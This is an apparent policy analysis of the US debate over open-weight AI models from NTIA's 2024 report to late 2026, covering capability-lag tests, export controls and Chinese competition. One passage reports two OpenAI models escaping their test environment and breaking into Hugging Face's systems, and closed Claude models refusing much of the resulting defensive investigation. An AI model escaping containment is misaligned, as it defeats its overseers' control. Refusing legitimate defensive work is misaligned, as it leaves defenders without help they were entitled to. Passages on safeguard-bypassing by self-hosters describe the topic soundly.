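The government may have little time to respond before open models catch up with closed ones. Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, told NTIA that an open model had once needed about 28 months to approach a closed one, but that Llama 2 had rivalled OpenAI's GPT-3.5 after about eight. Unlearn.AI estimated six months to a year, while Meta thought that no general estimate was possible. Acting that quickly may be difficult, since NTIA's report came nine months after the executive order and contained only recommendations.

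For some models, the government may not be able to observe a dangerous ability in a closed model before an open one acquires it. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told NTIA that most biological design tools were open models from academic laboratories. If one of these tools were the first model to acquire a dangerous ability, the government would have to test it before its release. NTIA's proposal for pre-release testing might allow this if the criteria covered such small models.

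### One row of the weapon-risk grid

In an appendix, NTIA used a grid to show how officials might connect evidence to a response, with the example of a model that helps someone make a weapon. One axis is how much training the person needs, and the other is how easily they can get the materials. The row below applies when a specialist supplier sells the materials without legal restrictions.

| Person who can make the weapon with the model's help | Responses to consider |
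|---|---|
| Someone with a specialised doctorate | Restrict the materials |
| Someone with a specialised master's degree | Restrict the materials or certain classes of model |
| Someone with a specialised bachelor's degree, or a hobbyist | Either of those, or control the fine-tuning of closed models on sensitive data |
| An average adult | The same three responses |

If tests show that a person with a master's degree could succeed, officials should consider restricting either the materials or the relevant models. If a later model makes the work easy enough for a hobbyist, they can also consider controls on how customers fine-tune closed models, for example with biological data. If the work still requires a doctorate, restricting models is no longer among the options. NTIA did not explain why, but presumably few people have that training and those who do need less help.

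The materials matter just as much. If the law already regulates their supplier heavily, the grid's recommendation is to do nothing when only someone with a master's degree could succeed, but to restrict models when a hobbyist could.

NTIA offered the grid as an illustration and left specialists to set the actual thresholds. In the grid, restricting models means limiting access to closed models as well as open weights, which fits OTI's case for common rules. But the grid does not include whether weights already in circulation give the same help, which is the third condition of NTIA's test.

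### Trivedi's statement and other responses

Trivedi responded the day NTIA published its report, in the Open Technology Institute's *NTIA's Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models' Importance to America's Economy* (2024). He welcomed the agency's account of the benefits of open models and its focus on marginal risk, and called its demand for rigorous evidence one of "the right starting points for policymaking".

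He also wrote that NTIA had found restrictions "not currently warranted". That is a fair summary of its immediate advice, and he mentioned the agency's call to monitor risks and respond quickly. But he left out its conclusion that restrictions might be appropriate later, though the word "currently" allows for that. He did not repeat OTI's view of the overall balance or mention that NTIA had declined to endorse it.

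The government's own publicity had a similar emphasis. In a fact sheet, NTIA (2024) described its recommendations as "in support of" making the key components of powerful models widely available. PBS's *White House says no need to restrict open-source AI, for now* (2024), an Associated Press story, began with the White House "coming out in favor of" the technology. The Center for Democracy & Technology, which had helped to organise the joint letter, was more exact, telling MeriTalk, a government technology news site, that there was "not yet enough evidence" of novel risks to justify new restrictions.

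Two groups had asked for firmer policies in March, before NTIA published its report. The Center for AI Policy's *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) recommended better forecasting of highly capable AI and also that the government keep the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available. NTIA accepted the need for better monitoring and left restrictions on weights as a possibility. The group had estimated that open models were about a year and a half behind closed ones, which would give officials more time than Stability AI's recent figures suggest.

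The Center for Data Innovation (2024) wanted the government to leave open models unrestricted and to defend them abroad. It drew on earlier disputes over encryption to argue that restrictions would slow innovation without reducing the risks. NTIA shared some of these doubts but would not rule out restrictions.

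## November 2024 to December 2026: OTI's later work and the test of events

In November 2024, as a new administration prepared to take office, Trivedi and Meysenburg (2024) asked the government to do more for open models than OTI had requested in its March filing. They wrote their report, *Openness in Artificial Intelligence Models*, in their own names, with a note that its views were not New America's, whereas the March filing had stated OTI's position.

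### The November 2024 report

Trivedi and Meysenburg listed five ways in which a model can be open:

1. Other people can download, change, share and use its code.
2. Its licence allows outsiders to use the model.
3. Its developer is transparent about "model inputs", which the authors take to include data sources and weights.
4. Its developer explains what misuse it expects and how to limit the harm.
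5. It follows open technical standards, so that customers can switch between models and different models can work together.

Licences and technical standards are new since OTI's March table, which sorted models by code, weights and disclosure. Standards matter for competition because a company that has built its products around one supplier's model may find it expensive to switch, even when a cheaper model appears. Common standards would make switching cheaper whether the models were open or closed.

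The definition works badly for weights, which are a result of training, not an input to it. Unlike disclosing data sources, publishing weights permanently gives away the model. Trivedi and Meysenburg discussed neither this permanence, which OTI had also left out in March, nor biological weapons.

Their argument on security is fuller than the filing's. They wrote that every program has flaws, whatever its licence, and that a programmer can create one by leaving out a pair of quotation marks. Researchers who run an open model on their own machines can attack it in ways that the owner of a closed service might forbid, and what they learn can make later versions harder to manipulate. Independent reviewers can also vet the code, weights and training data, if the developer has published all three. This is a sound case for letting outsiders look for faults, but it is less reassuring about copies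 already in circulation, because anyone who prefers the faulty version can keep it.

On misuse, Trivedi and Meysenburg again cited Microsoft's report on state hackers and again accepted that open models add to the problem of child abuse images. They also named another danger, AI models that could power new kinds of cyberattack, but did not analyse it separately. By 2026 this danger was central to the argument over open weights.

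The paper's recommendations went further than March's in two respects. OTI had asked officials only to keep open models in mind when dividing liability for insecure software. The paper opposed any "broad restrictions on open models", including export controls, licensing requirements and broad liability for what other people do with a model. It also called for legislators to give developers incentives to be as open as possible, where Trivedi had earlier asked only that open models be able to flourish beside closed ones. It still supported common rules, but in a firmer form that would require all developers to provide access to training data and explain how they deal with misuse. It also endorsed NTIA's plan for monitoring marginal risk.

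Most of their evidence still came from software, especially Linux, the free operating-system kernel inside every Android phone. But they had found one example in AI research, where a team from Carnegie Mellon and Apple had used Mistral's open models to produce better training text, which let them train more accurate models with less data and time.

### Federal policy after the executive order

In January 2025, President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110, which had led to NTIA's inquiry. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 still encouraged open-weight models and left the choice between open and closed release to developers.

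Another part of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, now does some of the monitoring NTIA had proposed. It has tested a series of Chinese open-weight models, including Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and DeepSeek V4 in April 2026. The fullest published example is its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Z.ai, a Beijing company, had published the model's weights on 16 June. CAISI downloaded them, ran the model on its own servers and judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025.

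In CAISI's safeguard tests, GLM-5.2 refused most requests with an openly malicious purpose, but it never refused on ten tasks that involved turning a software flaw into a working attack with no stated bad motive. CAISI added that people who host an open-weight model themselves can bypass its safeguards.

This is the evidence-gathering that NTIA had in mind, but it goes no further. CAISI set no threshold at which the government would act, and it tested GLM-5.2 after the release, when the United States had no way to withdraw the model.

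Under an order that Trump signed in June 2026, officials may get access to certain models for testing in the 30 days before release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported in August that the resulting voluntary scheme would exempt open models. According to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua based on American press accounts, the scheme covers closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities. American open-weight models could come under review later if they make a breakthrough.

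OTI had wanted one baseline for every foundation model, but open models got more favourable treatment. The exemption makes some sense while open models trail closed ones, because officials will usually see a new ability in a closed model first. But a missed danger does more harm in an open model, because nobody can withdraw it.

Export controls, which OTI and its fellow signers had feared in 2024, also applied to closed models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic disabled both models worldwide because it could not check each user's nationality in real time.

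### The 2026 dispute over restricting open weights

The question of restrictions returned in July 2026 because the Chinese developer Moonshot had released a strong new model, Kimi K3, and American businesses were adopting cheap Chinese models. ChinaTechNews.com's *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), relaying an Axios report, said officials were considering procurement limits, security warnings and regulatory pressure to discourage the use of Chinese models. The Commerce Department had earlier considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would have cut Americans off from their technology unless the government granted a licence.

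On 24 July a group of companies replied with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and to give start-ups and researchers more computing power. They conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of them and altered copies are hard to trace. They argued in response that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'.

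More than 200 organisations signed the letter, and many would profit from what they recommend. Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell the chips on which people run open models. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and CoreWeave rent out the machines. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI start-ups, and Meta and Mistral publish weights themselves. The letter also defends distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs, which helps developers catch up with the leaders. OpenAI signed although its main products are closed, but Anthropic did not. Mozilla, an organiser of the 2024 letter to Commerce Secretary Raimondo, signed this one too, while OTI and the Center for Democracy & Technology did not. A coalition of civil-society groups and academics had given way to one of mostly commercial firms. Because so many signatories stand to gain, the length of the list is poor evidence for the letter's argument,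 though the argument may still be right.

In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. According to Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026), Hugging Face first asked closed Claude models to help it investigate, but they refused much of the work because requests to analyse an attack resembled requests to launch one. A version of the open model GLM-5.2 then helped the company work out how the intrusion had happened. The incident is better evidence than anything OTI cited for its claim that openness helps defenders. But it is only one case, and closed developers could reduce the problem by giving vetted defenders a less restricted model.

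Brookings also opposed a ban on Chinese models. It compared a ban to US tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which in its view raised prices at home while Chinese makers won markets elsewhere.

The case for limiting open-weight models rests on the fact that their release cannot be undone. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which supports many uses of open models and depends on them for some of its own research, set out the problem in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Suppose a closed model becomes able to find serious flaws in hospital software. Its developer can let hospitals and their suppliers use it first. If an open model with the same ability comes out before they have fixed the flaws, criminals can use it unobserved to attack any hospital that is still vulnerable.

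That argument supports delaying some releases more clearly than banning them, and one Chinese developer has accepted it in practice. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August because the model was so good at exploiting security flaws. Two weeks is little time to fix such flaws. A longer delay would need a government to require it, and the American government cannot impose one on a company in Beijing.

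Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, took this as a reason to compete. He accepted that open-weight models are harder to make safe, but argued that an American withdrawal would leave the world with Chinese models and no better safeguards. He wanted the government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models met set standards of performance and safety. He also thought the United States and China would agree on limits more easily if both had leading open models on which they could make concessions. The plan's weak point is that it relies on safeguards users cannot remove, and AISI wrote that no current approach guarantees safety.

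US law on open-weight models is no more settled than it was in 2024. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) found it still unclear whether weights count as speech. In *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, Zhou (2026) reported that the government had not put the Chinese developers on the Entity List as of mid-October.

### China and American open models

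OTI had told NTIA that China could train its own models and would distrust American ones. The claim about distrust was contradicted on 1 November 2024, when Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at institutes under the army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early Llama model into a tool for military intelligence work. This shows that people working for the Chinese army were willing to build on American weights, though not that Llama made the army more capable. Trivedi and Meysenburg did not repeat the claim about distrust in their report later that month.

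OTI was right that China could do without American models, and events have gone well beyond what it described. In the lecture *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) gives a timeline of important open-weight releases. Its entries for 2026 are GLM-5, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, all of them Chinese. On 3 December 2026 the top open-weight model on an index of general ability was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323. These scores come from the testing company Artificial Analysis and are reported in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026).

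The evidence therefore weakens the premise as OTI stated it and makes it less important. A Chinese laboratory has little reason to want an American open model that is worse than a Chinese one, and policymakers in Washington now worry about American dependence on Chinese models.

OTI had also warned that restricting American open models would give other countries an advantage. China gained that advantage without any general American restriction on publishing weights, though such a restriction might have widened the gap.

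### Competition and research access

Developers have widely adopted open models. In a survey for Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), 79% of developers used open models and 71% used closed ones, with half using both. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 had open weights, and seven of those eight were Chinese. Neither figure describes the whole market, because Mozilla campaigns for openness and OpenRouter's customers want to switch between models. Even so, the figures are hard to reconcile with a market controlled by a few closed developers.

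Price is part of the reason, though low prices help criminals as well as start-ups. AISI estimated that one long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

NTIA had doubted that open weights would do much for competition among the most advanced developers. Moonshot and Z.ai are now close enough to the leaders to put pressure on them, which is more than NTIA or OTI expected. But both companies are well funded, and CAISI put Z.ai's market value at $65 billion in July 2026. The survey also supports OTI's concession about computing power, since infrastructure cost was the most common complaint and developers got open models into finished products less often than closed ones.

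OTI's hopes for local communities now have better evidence behind them than in 2024, when none of its examples was an AI model. Mozilla described a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, and a model small enough to run on an East African farmer's phone and diagnose diseased cassava leaves without a signal.

Open weights have helped researchers, but in fewer ways than OTI wanted. AISI and CAISI both run downloaded models on terms that no developer can change or withdraw, but they seldom get the information about training that OTI valued most. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the full account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), argues for publishing data and code as well as weights, as Ai2 does with its fully open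 models. Stanford HAI's *Open Weight Models Aren't Enough* makes the same argument.

So the evidence supports OTI's position on competition among products and access to weights, but not the hope that openness about weights would lead to openness about everything else.

### Misuse and the shrinking lag

OTI's remaining premise was that, apart from abuse images, nobody had shown that open models add much risk. This was fairly easy to defend in early 2024, because even the best closed models gave hackers little help and open models were weaker. Open models have since become far more capable and are now close behind the leading models.

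How closely depends on what the tester measures:

| Measure | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| General ability (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release |
| General ability (Raschka) | Amazon Ergo | 175 days at release |
| General ability (CAISI) | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| General ability (Digital Watch, on CAISI's tests) | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
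| Hacking (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |

For each open model, Raschka counted the days between the first time a publicly available closed model reached the same score and the release of the open model's weights. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was the first such closed model to reach the score of K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December, 93 days had passed since Fable 5.1 reached that score, and no open model had exceeded it. Laboratories may have had private models that good earlier, which would make the true lag longer.

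AISI's figure is the most relevant to misuse. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in hacking through most of 2025, so the gap has narrowed. In one of its tests, an attacker must complete 32 steps on a simulated company network, which AISI thinks would take an expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. The network had no active defenders, so even a complete success would not prove that a model could break into a well-protected company.

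The policymaking runway, NTIA's term for the time officials have before open models catch up, is therefore short.

Kimi K3, released in July 2026, was still far behind the leading American models in one kind of hacking, turning known flaws in the Chrome browser's engine into working attacks. CAISI gave it 32% on ExploitBench, which tests this skill. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, which also reported that K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

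Kimi K3's score measures the model's capabilities, not its marginal risk. None of these tests measures how much more attackers can do with an open model than without it, or accounts for the repairs defenders make using the model. CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 answers sensitive biology questions more readily than American models has the same limit, because CAISI checked whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were accurate.

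No one has shown how much extra damage open weights cause in hacking, so the premise remains unsettled. But OTI can no longer argue that the models are hardly worth misusing.
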